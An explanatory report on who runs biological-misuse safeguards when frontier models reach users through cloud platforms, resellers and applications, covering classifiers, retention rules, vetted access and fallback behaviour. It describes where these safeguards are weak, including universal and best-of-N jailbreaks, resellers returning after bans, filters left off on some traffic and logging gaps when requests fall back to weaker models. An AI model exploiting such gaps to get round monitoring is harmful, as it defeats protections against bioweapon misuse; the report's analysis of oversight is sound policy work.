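# Who is responsible for biological misuse safeguards when frontier AI models are served through cloud platforms and intermediaries

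## How models reach users through other companies, and what biological safeguards consist of

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. A handful of companies train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but many customers never deal with these companies directly. They use the models through a cloud provider's catalogue, a service that resells many companies' models, or a product that someone else built. Safeguards against biological misuse are measures meant to keep a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. When customers reach a model indirectly, these safeguards depend on several companies, each of which controls only part of the route between the user and the model and sees only part of what passes along it.

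A small biotech firm might subscribe to a research application that searches papers and helps plan experiments. When one of the firm's scientists types a question, the application adds its own instructions and sends the text to a large language model. The application's maker buys access to that model from a cloud provider, which licenses it from the company that trained it.

| Role | What it does | In the example |
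|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | The company that licensed the model to the cloud provider |
| Host | Operates the computers and software on which the model answers requests | The cloud provider or the developer, depending on their deal |
| Seller | Contracts with the customer and sends the bill | The cloud provider, whose customer is the application's maker |
| Aggregator | Offers many companies' models through one account and one interface | Absent here; it would sit between the application and the cloud |
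| Application builder | Puts its own product on top of another company's model | The maker of the research application |
| End user | Types the request and reads the answer | The scientist |

One company can fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does on its website, where it is developer, host, seller and application builder. The roles can also be split between companies without the customer having reason to notice, since the company that bills the customer may not be the one running the model. Anthropic lists these routes to its Claude models: its own subscriptions; its own API (the channel through which software sends requests); Claude Platform on Amazon's cloud and on Google's; Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI); Microsoft Foundry; Amazon Bedrock; and third-party platforms that run on Claude.

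Early thinking about safe deployment assumed fewer companies between developer and user. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that developers should let people use models remotely instead of handing out copies, because whoever runs the interface can monitor use, cut off people who break the rules, and change the rules later. He recognised that other companies would build applications on top, and noted that the API's operator could still check the prompts those applications sent. But in his main examples, one company both made the model and ran the interface. He also suggested a central hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. Today's cloud catalogues host many developers' models, but it is much less clear whether they also decide who may use which capabilities.

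### Why biology gets its own safeguards

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained why it puts biology first. A pathogen with pandemic potential could do so much damage that the expected harm is large even if attempts are rare. Defences against such pathogens are harder to build than defences against computer attacks, and a biological attack might come with little warning. Anthropic ranked chemical weapons lower because causing a catastrophe with them would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give someone a chance to notice.

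How much a model actually helps is harder to establish. In a trial that Anthropic described in the same report, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on the graders' rubric, against 25% for those with only the internet. Every participant still made critical errors, and writing a plan is far easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey were more pessimistic in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for the research institute RAND, arguing that models could already guide motivated users. Models have since become more capable, and in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic judged that its newer model, Claude Fable 5, could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable elsewhere.

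Weapons research and medical research overlap. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. The same question can come from a drug company or from someone planning a weapon, and it is often impossible to tell which from the text alone. Blocking all of biology would be simple, and Anthropic came close to doing it when it launched Fable 5, but it would also block medical research. Safeguards therefore combine text filters with information about users. When a model reaches users through several companies, one company may run the filters while another holds the user information.

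### The layers and what each one needs

The first detailed public account of such a set of safeguards is Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a tier of protection in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic expected that an adversary without expert training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak, which is a way of wording prompts that gets past a model's restrictions on most questions in a field without making the answers much worse. The safeguards are meant to make those jailbreaks rare and short-lived. Anthropic conceded that its protection is weaker if a small amount of help is enough. In that case, the layers that depend on a user's history contribute little, and the real-time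 filter provides nearly all the protection.

Refusal training is the oldest layer. The developer trains the model to decline requests for help with weapons, which requires control of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The refusals work without anyone seeing users' requests, so they carry over to every host and application. They are also fairly easy to defeat. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that widely known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most models then available. Further training on a customer's data can also remove them.

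A real-time classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers as they happen and can block them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built its own. Staff sorted uses of the model into prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible, generated artificial examples of each, and trained language models to tell them apart. A company can operate a classifier only if the traffic passes through its systems in readable form and it can withhold answers. In the scientist's case, the host meets these conditions. The application builder also meets them for its own product, but its filter doesn't cover the model's other customers. A developer that is not the host meets them only if the host runs the developer's filter or routes traffic to the developer.

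There is decent evidence that the method works. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version of the classifiers on the first of eight chemical-weapons questions, and four got answers to all eight, each needing an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic cautioned that its production classifiers were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests, so the deployed system may be easier to beat.

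A classifier also protects only the routes where someone has turned it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where it collects human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. This happened on the developer's own platforms, and serving a model through a chain of companies adds more places where a classifier could be left off.

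Offline monitoring means analysing stored prompts and answers afterwards to find patterns across requests or accounts. Anthropic wrote that it can outperform a real-time filter because it does not have to keep pace with a live conversation. However, it cannot take back an answer that the user has already read. If a weapons project takes dozens of questions over several weeks, only someone who keeps the text and can tell which requests came from the same person can see the pattern. The cloud provider in the example receives requests under the application builder's account, and cannot tell which came from the scientist unless the application passes along some identifier. Some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the service keeps no prompts or answers once a request is complete, so it has nothing to analyse later.

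Anthropic's view of this layer has shifted. In February 2026, it wrote that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring because the results were not actionable enough. By September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed data retention among the requirements for safe access to biological capabilities. Between the two statements, Anthropic had investigated several research programmes whose requests looked like ordinary science, and its classifiers had let some of those requests through by design. The two positions are compatible if the first was about finding jailbreaks and the second about identifying who is behind plausible research, but Anthropic did not say this explicitly.

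To check and suspend accounts, a company must know who a user is and be able to shut that user out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches how a single developer might do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some threshold. In the sketch, the developer verifies identities, suspends an account temporarily after repeated suspicious requests, and then warns and bans the user if the requests continue. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. In the scientist's case, the cloud provider's customer is the application builder, and suspending that account would cut off everyone who uses the application. Only the application builder or the scientist's employer can suspend her without cutting off the other users. The safety case also requires the safeguards to stay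 in place for the whole deployment, so a developer that serves its model through other companies would have to make claims about how those companies behave.

Safeguards are even harder to enforce when an intermediary doesn't cooperate. One account that Anthropic investigated turned out to be a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, Anthropic banned every account it had linked to a reseller platform, but the operator returned within days.

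The last layer, vetted access, exists because strict filters also block legitimate researchers. Its operator has to check the institution and the person, lift the filter for only that person, and monitor what happens afterwards. In November 2025, Anthropic began exempting individual employees of large organisations instead of the whole organisation. A single life sciences company can hold up to 10,000 of these exemptions. For versions of Claude on classified US government networks, Anthropic relies on security clearances, so the government does the vetting.

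The exemption has since become almost a separate product. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users in June 2026, it described the model as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. Life scientists can now apply for access to advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two customers can therefore use the same weights under different filters, depending on what someone has verified about them.

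That is awkward for users who reach a model through a chain of intermediaries. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, but the biotech firm's agreement is with an application builder. In Anthropic's parallel programme for cybersecurity, users of third-party platforms must ask the platform to link their account before they can apply, so they can't be vetted without the platform's cooperation.

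### What Anthropic disclosed about other companies' platforms

The ASL-3 rules required Anthropic to document how models deployed through partners would meet all the other criteria in the partner's environment, where the safeguards might differ. In a one-line response in an appendix to its safeguards report, Anthropic said it had documented the measures internally but would not share them for confidentiality reasons. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic said it keeps testing whether its safeguards perform consistently across product surfaces and conducts a review before putting a model on a new one.

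In the companion report, Anthropic went a little further, stating that its classifiers were consistent across environments and its access controls uniform. It rewards people who report jailbreaks, and its contractors watch forums and black markets for new ones, whichever route a user takes. Offline monitoring and rapid repair of classifiers covered all environments "with some technical implementation differences". Anthropic did not say what these differences were, which company operated the classifiers on a partner's cloud, or who held the stored text.

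Anthropic was more specific about protecting model weights from theft. It wrote that third-party partners must implement security controls equivalent to its own, including multi-party code review, audit logging and penetration testing. It published no such requirement for misuse filters. Anthropic may have run the filters itself on every platform, leaving nothing for partners to take on, or the division of work may have been among the details it kept confidential, and the published text is consistent with both.

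### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Who must apply the safeguard?" can mean who is able to, who has promised to, who is legally bound to, or who ought to. A company is able to apply a given layer of safeguards if it has the position in the traffic, the readable text or the account records that the layer needs. It may have promised to do so in a contract or a published policy. Anthropic, for instance, lists its Responsible Scaling Policy among its voluntary commitments. A company is legally bound if a statute, a regulator or a court imposes the duty, whether or not the company agreed to it. Who ought to apply the safeguard is open to argument about cost, knowledge and fairness.

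The answer to each question may be a different company. In the scientist's case, the host may be able to run a classifier without having promised to. The developer may have promised a classifier on servers it does not operate. The application builder may know the scientist's name but have no legal duty to act on what she types. Ability constrains the other three, because a company that cannot see or stop a request can keep its promise or meet a legal duty only by getting another company in the chain to act.

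## Who runs the model and where the blocking filters sit

A company can block a biological request in real time only if it handles the traffic between the user and the model. That company is usually the host, but the customer's bill does not reliably show who the host is. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers Claude through two services, and customers pay for both through AWS. On Amazon Bedrock, its catalogue of models, AWS operates the system that answers requests. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates that system, even when it runs on AWS hardware, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*.

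The data processor, meaning the company that handles prompts and answers on the customer's behalf, is likewise AWS on Bedrock and Anthropic on Claude Platform. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs the model on Bedrock. An Anthropic engineer therefore could not adjust a filter there directly.

Google Cloud also sells Claude in two versions, each named for the company that manages it. Google operates the "Google managed" version as part of its Agent Platform. It also bills customers and governs how the service handles data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. With the "Anthropic managed" version, customers use Anthropic's own platform but log in and pay through Google. Both versions can run on Google's hardware, so the owner of the machines isn't necessarily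 the host either.

Anthropic operates every version of Claude offered in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's model catalogue. Customers choose between "hosted on Azure", which uses Microsoft's cloud hardware, and "hosted on Anthropic", which uses Anthropic's. When Microsoft launched the Azure option, it confirmed that Anthropic is the operator and data processor. The most capable models, Fable and Mythos, are available only as "hosted on Anthropic", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. A company can therefore log in with Microsoft credentials and pay Microsoft for Fable, while the answers come from a service that Anthropic runs on its own infrastructure.

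Microsoft operates the models it sells under its own Azure terms, including OpenAI's, and decides who is eligible for the restricted ones. Amazon and Google also offer OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. Anyone can download those weights, so a cloud provider can run its own copy without OpenAI handling any of the traffic.

| Arrangement | Host | Seller | Data processor | Who can change the biology filter |
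|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | Anthropic writes the changes; AWS probably has to install them |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS bills; the customer accepts Anthropic's terms | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude on Google's Agent Platform (Google managed) | Google | Google | Google | Anthropic writes the changes; Google probably has to install them |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Google bills | Anthropic, by implication | Anthropic |
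| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic, on Microsoft's hardware | Microsoft bills | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Microsoft bills | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models sold by Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft and the customer control Azure's general filters; control of any OpenAI biology filter is unclear |

The last column is partly inference. The best evidence for it is a dated note in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on August 6, 2026 in its own apps and on its own platform, with Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google's Agent Platform and Foundry "to follow". So Anthropic writes the new version, and for a while the same model has different filters on different routes. AWS presumably has to help install the update on Bedrock,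 since AWS operates the system and Anthropic's staff can't access it.

Hosting doesn't fully explain the delay, because Anthropic itself operates Claude Platform on AWS and the Foundry service, and both were in the later group. Until an update arrives, the slower routes may keep blocking innocent questions from biologists that the new version would allow, or letting through harmful requests that it would block.

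When Claude runs on Azure through Foundry, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers on Azure but stores the safety classifiers' scores on its own systems. Anthropic can therefore run its filter on another company's hardware and see the results while the text stays in the cloud the customer chose. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report did not specify which company operated the classifiers on a partner's cloud, but for Foundry, at least, it now appears to be Anthropic.

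### What happens when the filter fires on Bedrock

Suppose the scientist's research application uses Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, and one of her questions triggers the biology classifier. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* together describe what happens.

1. Before it can use Fable 5 at all, the application builder has to opt in to AWS review of its traffic.
2. The application sends her question to Bedrock, along with its own instructions and any documents she has attached. In Anthropic's apps, the classifier checks everything the model reads, including files and search results. If it works the same way on Bedrock, an attached paper could trigger a block even though her question is harmless.
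3. If the classifier blocks the request before the model has written anything, Bedrock returns an empty answer with HTTP code 200, the code for a successful request. One field in the response reads "refusal", and another gives the restriction category, in this case "bio".
4. If the classifier fires partway through an answer, the application has already received some of the text. Anthropic tells customers to treat that text as incomplete and discard it, but the application builder has to do the discarding.
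5. The application decides what to show her. Bedrock does not try another model on its own.

Many companies monitor their software by counting errors, which misses refusals because they return a success code. Anthropic therefore advises application builders to log refusals as a separate signal. If a builder ignores this advice, a user could trigger the biology filter all day without anyone at the company noticing. The builder would be missing useful information, because it receives the "bio" label and may also know who typed the question, which AWS usually doesn't know.

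But the label is weak evidence of bad intent. Anthropic's classifier deliberately blocks a large fraction of questions in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research. Anthropic also reports few false positives in the biology category. These can both be true if it counts a blocked drug-design question as a correct block, which would be reasonable given the filter's purpose. An application builder with life-science customers should still expect to see the label often, mostly from people doing their jobs.

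A model can also decline a request because of its training, without a classifier blocking it. Anthropic notes that both kinds of refusal produce the same "refusal" signal, and that the category field shows which classifier was responsible. The field is empty when a refusal fits none of the named categories. An application that checks only for "refusal" can't distinguish biology blocks from other refusals.

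Anthropic charges for biology refusals even when the model has written nothing, in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it states that its billing rules apply on every platform. AWS's page for Fable 5, however, lists refusals issued before any output as free. AWS may not have updated its page since Anthropic changed the rule. If the page is correct, repeated probing is cheaper on Bedrock than on Anthropic's API, and a safeguard that works through pricing depends on the company that bills the customer.

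### Which routes fall back to a weaker model

When a request to Fable 5 is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, the app usually reruns it on a less capable Opus model and shows a notice that the model has changed. For biology, chemistry and life sciences, the replacement is currently Opus 5. Users can turn this switching off, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation.

Software that calls the model directly gets no fallback model by default. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this complicated independent testing of Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, an older Opus model answered the flagged questions in Fable's place, and testers who used the coding app had to search its logs to find out which ones. Testers who used the API got refusals to those questions unless they had set up a fallback.

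On Anthropic's API and the Anthropic-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud, customers can set up a fallback with a one-line option, still in beta. Anthropic's servers then retry each blocked request on the model Anthropic recommends for that category. Bedrock doesn't support this option, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*, and neither does the Google-managed version or Foundry. Customers there have to write the retry themselves or use Anthropic's software development kit, which can handle retries on any platform once they list the replacement models.

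It is unclear whether Claude Platform on AWS has the one-line fallback option. Anthropic's page on refusals lists the option only for the API and Google Cloud. But according to its page for Claude Platform on AWS, the platform has the same features as the API apart from a list of exceptions, which doesn't include fallback. A customer would have to test it. Foundry is further evidence that the host alone doesn't determine which features are available, since Anthropic runs the service there and still doesn't offer server-side fallback.

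Which routes fall back automatically matters little for safety. If the customer has not set up a fallback, a blocked request ends in a refusal, which is the cautious outcome. Otherwise, the request goes to a weaker model with its own safeguards, and Opus 5 also has classifiers that can block it again. Anthropic matches each model's safeguards to its capability, so a question that is too risky for Fable to answer may be acceptable for Opus.

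The burden falls mainly on legitimate users. If the application builder never wrote the retry, a scientist gets no answer where someone using Anthropic's own app would have received one. With the server-side option, Anthropic either picks the replacement model or limits the customer to a list of permitted ones. On Bedrock, the customer's code picks the replacement and need not follow Anthropic's recommendation.

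### Filters that customers can adjust

Fable 5's biology classifier runs with the model on every route. It is a separate program, but to customers it looks as fixed as the refusals trained into the model's weights. Anthropic and AWS document how to handle a biology refusal but offer no setting to turn the classifier off.

AWS treats these restrictions largely as the developer's responsibility. In AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, two of its engineers distinguish between the refusals a developer trains into its model, the developer's usage policies, and AWS's own abuse detection. They advise customers to check whether the developer permits their use before building anything. They write that some restrictions are absolute, while the developer may grant exceptions to others.

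Cloud providers also supply filters that customers configure themselves, but these mostly address problems other than biological misuse. As of 2025, the standard categories in Bedrock Guardrails were hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model through its prompt. Azure's main categories were hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Neither list had a category for biology. A request that openly mentioned killing people might have triggered the violence filter, but a technical question about a pathogen could easily have passed. Google advertises its equivalent, Model Armor, as protection against prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) and tampered software tools, which are threats to the customer's own systems.

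Bedrock customers can also write their own description of a topic to block, such as biological weapons. This might help an honest application builder, especially one whose product has nothing to do with biology and who can therefore block the whole subject. A research application can't do that without blocking its own customers, so its maker would have to describe how dangerous biology differs from ordinary biology. A few sentences in a settings page are unlikely to separate the two better than Anthropic's purpose-built classifier, which still blocks much legitimate work.

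An optional filter can protect an application builder from its users, but someone who opened a cloud account to misuse a model would control the filter and leave it off. Configurable filters should therefore count for very little when a developer claims that its model is safe on a partner's platform, unless the host makes them compulsory.

Azure comes closer to that for the models it sells itself. All customers can adjust how severe content must be before the filters block it, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Microsoft accepts such requests only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may set stricter conditions for turning off abuse monitoring on some advanced models. The approval requirement gives Microsoft control over its general filters, but it doesn't establish who would block a biological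 request to an OpenAI model on Azure. Microsoft's access policy has no separate rule for biology, and OpenAI's classifiers would screen those requests only if Microsoft ran the classifiers or sent the traffic to OpenAI.

### When a vetted biologist needs the filter lifted

Suppose the scientist designs vaccines and the filter keeps blocking her work. On a cloud platform, lifting the block can be technically simple. AWS (2026) offers Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 that keeps its full biology capabilities, as a separate model with limited access. Someone can use the cloud's ordinary access controls to give her account permission to use Mythos, without having to switch off a classifier for her in particular.

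Deciding whether she deserves that permission is harder, and for Claude the decision starts with Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Bedrock, the Google-managed service and Foundry list the current version, Mythos 5.2, with limited availability. Claude Platform on AWS lists no Mythos models. If her employer buys Claude through that platform, she may need another route to Mythos, even though Anthropic both vets her and runs the platform.

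The clearest account of how approval passes from developer to host concerns an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which went mainly to cybersecurity teams. In April 2026, AWS limited access to an initial list of approved organisations (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud vice president, announced a similar arrangement in which Google offered the model privately to selected customers.

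On Bedrock, each approved customer needed a dedicated AWS account. An Anthropic account executive submitted the account's ID, and a team at AWS added it to the list, usually within 24 hours. So customers could get access only if Anthropic chose them and AWS added their accounts. The short turnaround suggests that AWS was carrying out Anthropic's decision rather than vetting the customer again. The procedure for biologists may differ in its details, but AWS has to be involved in granting and revoking access as long as it operates Bedrock.

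That procedure approves an account, and an account can have many users. AWS's access controls let the customer's administrator specify which employees may call which models, so the scientist's employer ultimately decides who uses the model. If the employer gives the whole laboratory access, Anthropic's check on one biologist in effect covers everyone there. Foundry reduces this problem somewhat, because Anthropic directs Mythos customers there to use tokens tied to an identity in their own Microsoft directory instead of an API key that colleagues could share. The individual exemptions that Anthropic introduced in November 2025 address the same weakness, but they help only if the host can tell employees apart.

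The problem is worse if the scientist reaches the model through the research application, because her employer then has no cloud account to submit for approval. Approving the application builder's account would open Mythos to every user of the product unless the builder kept her traffic separate. For some models, Bedrock lets applications attach a user profile that attributes a request to a particular end customer. In principle, a profile could link the scientist to her approval, but someone would still have to vet her and apply a different filter to her requests. For now, it is probably safer for her employer to open its own cloud account and apply directly.

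Anthropic also decides on exemptions outside the Mythos programme. It told applicants for its rare disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for one.

Microsoft and OpenAI could each have a say in which safeguards apply to an OpenAI model on Azure. Microsoft can approve a customer's request to turn off Azure's general filters, based partly on its relationship with that customer. But a customer that buys only through Azure may not have the agreement with OpenAI needed for OpenAI's special access programme. The customer could therefore get Microsoft's approval and still face the biological restrictions that OpenAI trained into the model.

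## Who can see patterns across many requests

A real-time classifier checks each request as it arrives, and some misuse looks harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Each attempt looks like an ordinary refusal or answer, and only someone who sees the near-copies together can recognize the attack. Anthropic's other examples, espionage and data extortion, aren't biological, but the same reasoning applies to a bioweapons project spread over weeks of ordinary-looking laboratory questions.

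Finding such a pattern requires a record of past requests, but not necessarily their full text. For the models it sells itself, Microsoft scores customers partly on how often its classifiers flag their content, how severe that content is, and whether the behaviour looks deliberate, as repeated jailbreak attempts do. A company could keep scores like these without keeping any prompts. But the scores only help if a classifier flags something, and Anthropic's classifiers let some plausible-looking research requests through by design. Only a company that has stored the text can find a pattern of misuse in requests like those.

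### The earlier position: no access for the developer

Anthropic used to tell customers that it could not see their prompts on other companies' clouds. Anthropic (2024) stated in its terms for Bedrock that the technology it supplied to AWS gave it no access to a customer's AWS instance, including prompts and answers. Anthropic made the same commitment for Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI in an early version of its *Service Specific Terms*.

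Under the 2024 terms, AWS did send Anthropic usage data without the text, such as how much a customer used Claude and whether the customer had submitted harmful content. Anthropic could also require AWS to suspend a customer, so it could act on a report of harmful content without learning what the customer had asked.

The hosts didn't necessarily keep the missing record either, and for most Claude models they still don't. AWS, for example, keeps none of the traffic to Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the customer's settings. Google Cloud says prompt logging for other companies' models is off by default on its platform. With those models, the customer is probably the only party that can review a month of requests, and only if it kept its own log.

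### How Bedrock's rules changed in 2026

Since June 9, 2026, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention of prompts and answers for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, on every platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists each Fable and Mythos version up to 5.2. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that had it through a cloud platform. It changed nothing for Anthropic's consumer apps, which already stored conversations.

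AWS implemented the rule on Bedrock through a new setting called "provider_data_share", which allowed AWS to keep customers' prompts and answers and share them with Anthropic. Customers had to turn it on before they could call either model. In its launch post, AWS warned that the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary" and noted that Anthropic also required human review. AWS amended its service terms the same day. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, the new clause required customers of certain Anthropic models to consent to the transfer of their content and metadata to Anthropic for abuse detection.

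Customers objected quickly. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that AWS had given up Bedrock's main selling point, its neutrality between companies and model developers. Anthropic had become another processor of customers' data, so regulated companies would have to amend their data agreements and revisit the legal basis for each use. Farris also worried that US authorities could demand the data from Anthropic, but AWS is also a US company, so this risk was not entirely new. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quoted a German Reddit user who called the change a deal breaker, and another who could not legally share health data without a separate agreement with Anthropic. Reddit comments are poor evidence of how many customers felt the same way.

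The way AWS handled the launch caused as much annoyance as the rule. AWS gave security teams no notice, and anyone with the right key could change the setting for a whole account with a single command. Farris found that AWS published instructions for turning the setting on before any for blocking it.

It was also unclear where the data went. AWS told customers the data would leave AWS's boundary, while Anthropic said it would stay in AWS. Farris suggested both could be true if the text sat in storage on AWS while Anthropic's classifiers and a few approved reviewers read it there. Neither company had confirmed this explanation in writing.

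On June 12, three days after the launch, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models to comply with a US export-control directive. The models later became available again, and the transfer clause stayed in AWS's terms through the August 20 version.

AWS then dropped the clause from its September 1 terms, according to another comparison by ConductAtlas (2026). In its post introducing Fable 5.1, AWS described a different mode, "aws_review", in which Amazon staff carry out the human review inside AWS and Anthropic receives no prompts or answers. The same mode now applies to Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. AWS doesn't explain the change in its documentation. Customers' objections are the obvious explanation, and the new mode would resolve most of them.

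A later version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allows Anthropic to retain and review data from Covered Models, including data that passes through a cloud platform. In that version, the earlier statement that Anthropic has no access is subject to this right. Anthropic therefore has a contractual right to review text on Bedrock, even though AWS doesn't send it that text.

On Bedrock, AWS can now look for patterns across requests and Anthropic can't. This protects customers' confidentiality, but it keeps their text from Anthropic, which built the biology classifier and investigates biological misuse on its own platforms. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS runs automated analysis on all stored Fable traffic, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. AWS does not specify there whether the classifier is Anthropic's biology classifier or one of its own, or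 whether the reviewers have any training in biology. A reviewer without that training would have trouble telling a vaccine project from a weapons project, even with access to the whole month's requests.

### How a retention mode decides which models a customer can use

Bedrock customers don't switch retention on and off for each model. They choose the most intrusive treatment they are willing to accept, and AWS makes a model available only if that choice meets the model's minimum. AWS's *Data retention* puts the modes in this order:

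1. "none": AWS stores nothing and shares nothing.
2. "default": the model's ordinary policy applies. AWS may keep text to detect abuse, but the developer doesn't receive it.
3. "aws_review": AWS may keep prompts and answers and have its staff review them.
4. "provider_data_share": the setting from June, which AWS now calls legacy. It still satisfies any model that requires "aws_review", but AWS no longer shares anything under it.

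A customer can set a mode for a project or for its whole account in one AWS Region. AWS checks the project, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first setting it finds. If that setting is below the model's minimum, the request fails. All three Fable versions have a minimum of "aws_review".

Suppose the maker of the research application sets its account to "none" and one project to "aws_review". Its software can call Fable from that project, and AWS keeps the text of those calls for up to 30 days. Calls to Fable from anywhere else in the account fail. If the same project calls Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, because that model permits "none". The customer's setting allows AWS to store text, but the model's requirements determine what AWS stores.

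This leaves a gap in the record when an application falls back to a weaker model. If Fable blocks the scientist's question and the application retries it on Opus 4.8, AWS stores the blocked request but not the retry, so a reviewer could see what she asked Fable but not what Opus told her. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* already specified that such a retry follows the weaker model's data rules. The gap matters less if, as Anthropic assumes, the weaker model can't give much dangerous help.

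Customers can refuse the monitoring by not using the model. An administrator can forbid every mode except "none" across an organisation, which makes Fable unavailable to all its staff. As a temporary exception, customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can use Fable on Bedrock with zero data retention until December 31, 2026. That programme will let them hold the monitoring data themselves. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check their requests, but neither AWS nor Anthropic keeps a record to search afterwards.

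Even the full 30 days may be too short. If a weapons project takes three months, the log never holds more than about a third of it. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for longer, but that doesn't help if nothing was flagged. Anthropic also requires text to be kept for at least 30 days, while AWS keeps it for up to 30 days, so AWS meets the requirement only if it always keeps text for the full period.

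### How the rules differ between clouds and models

A cloud platform may store everything a customer sends to one model and nothing the customer sends to another. The table gives the standard rules, before any negotiated exemptions.

| Host and model | What the host stores | Who may review it |
|---|---|---|
| AWS: Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS software; AWS staff for flagged traffic |
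| AWS: OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | AWS software |
| Google: most Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google software and staff |
| Google: "Google Frontier Models" | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Google software; Google staff for flagged prompts |
| Google: "Advanced AI" from other developers | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google software and staff; developers' software |
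| Microsoft: OpenAI models sold by Azure | Flagged samples that need human review | Microsoft software and staff |
| Anthropic: Fable on its own API | All traffic, at least 30 days | Anthropic software; approved Anthropic staff for flagged traffic |

Many of Google Cloud's larger customers have a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract that replaces the standard online terms. These customers are exempt by default from prompt logging for most Gemini models, though Google's automated classifiers still check their requests. If a drug company with such an agreement uses one of these models, Google by default has no stored prompts to compare later.

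The only model listed in the "Google Frontier Models" tier is a version of Gemini 4 Argon with relaxed cybersecurity restrictions. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) describe a similar version of Gemini 4 Neon, for approved defensive security work, as a "Google Frontier Cyber Model". The tier therefore seems to be about cybersecurity, and a biologist using an ordinary Gemini model would fall under the looser rules that apply outside it.

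Its design could still be useful for biology. Google may log all prompts and answers, store them inside the customer's environment, and have software break them into anonymised "shingles", which usually means short overlapping pieces of text that a program can compare. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from human review but not from logging. Google can therefore look for repeated or related requests without its staff reading them. This would probably catch best-of-N jailbreaking, where the prompts are nearly identical, but it would be less effective at catching a biological project in which each question covers a different step.

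The "Advanced AI" tier covers every version of Claude Fable and Mythos, along with OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Before anyone can enable these models, someone authorized to bind the customer must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for the project. The addendum overrides the customer's earlier choices about prompt storage and lets Google keep the text outside the customer's account. Google lists no exemption for master-agreement customers in this tier. Some developers offer zero data retention for specific models, but they must approve each request for it.

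Google therefore stores more when a customer uses Fable or GPT Astra than when that customer uses most Gemini models. Differences in biological risk don't seem to justify this. Contracts with the other developers are a more likely reason, at least for Claude, since Google attributes some of its requirements for Fable to Anthropic.

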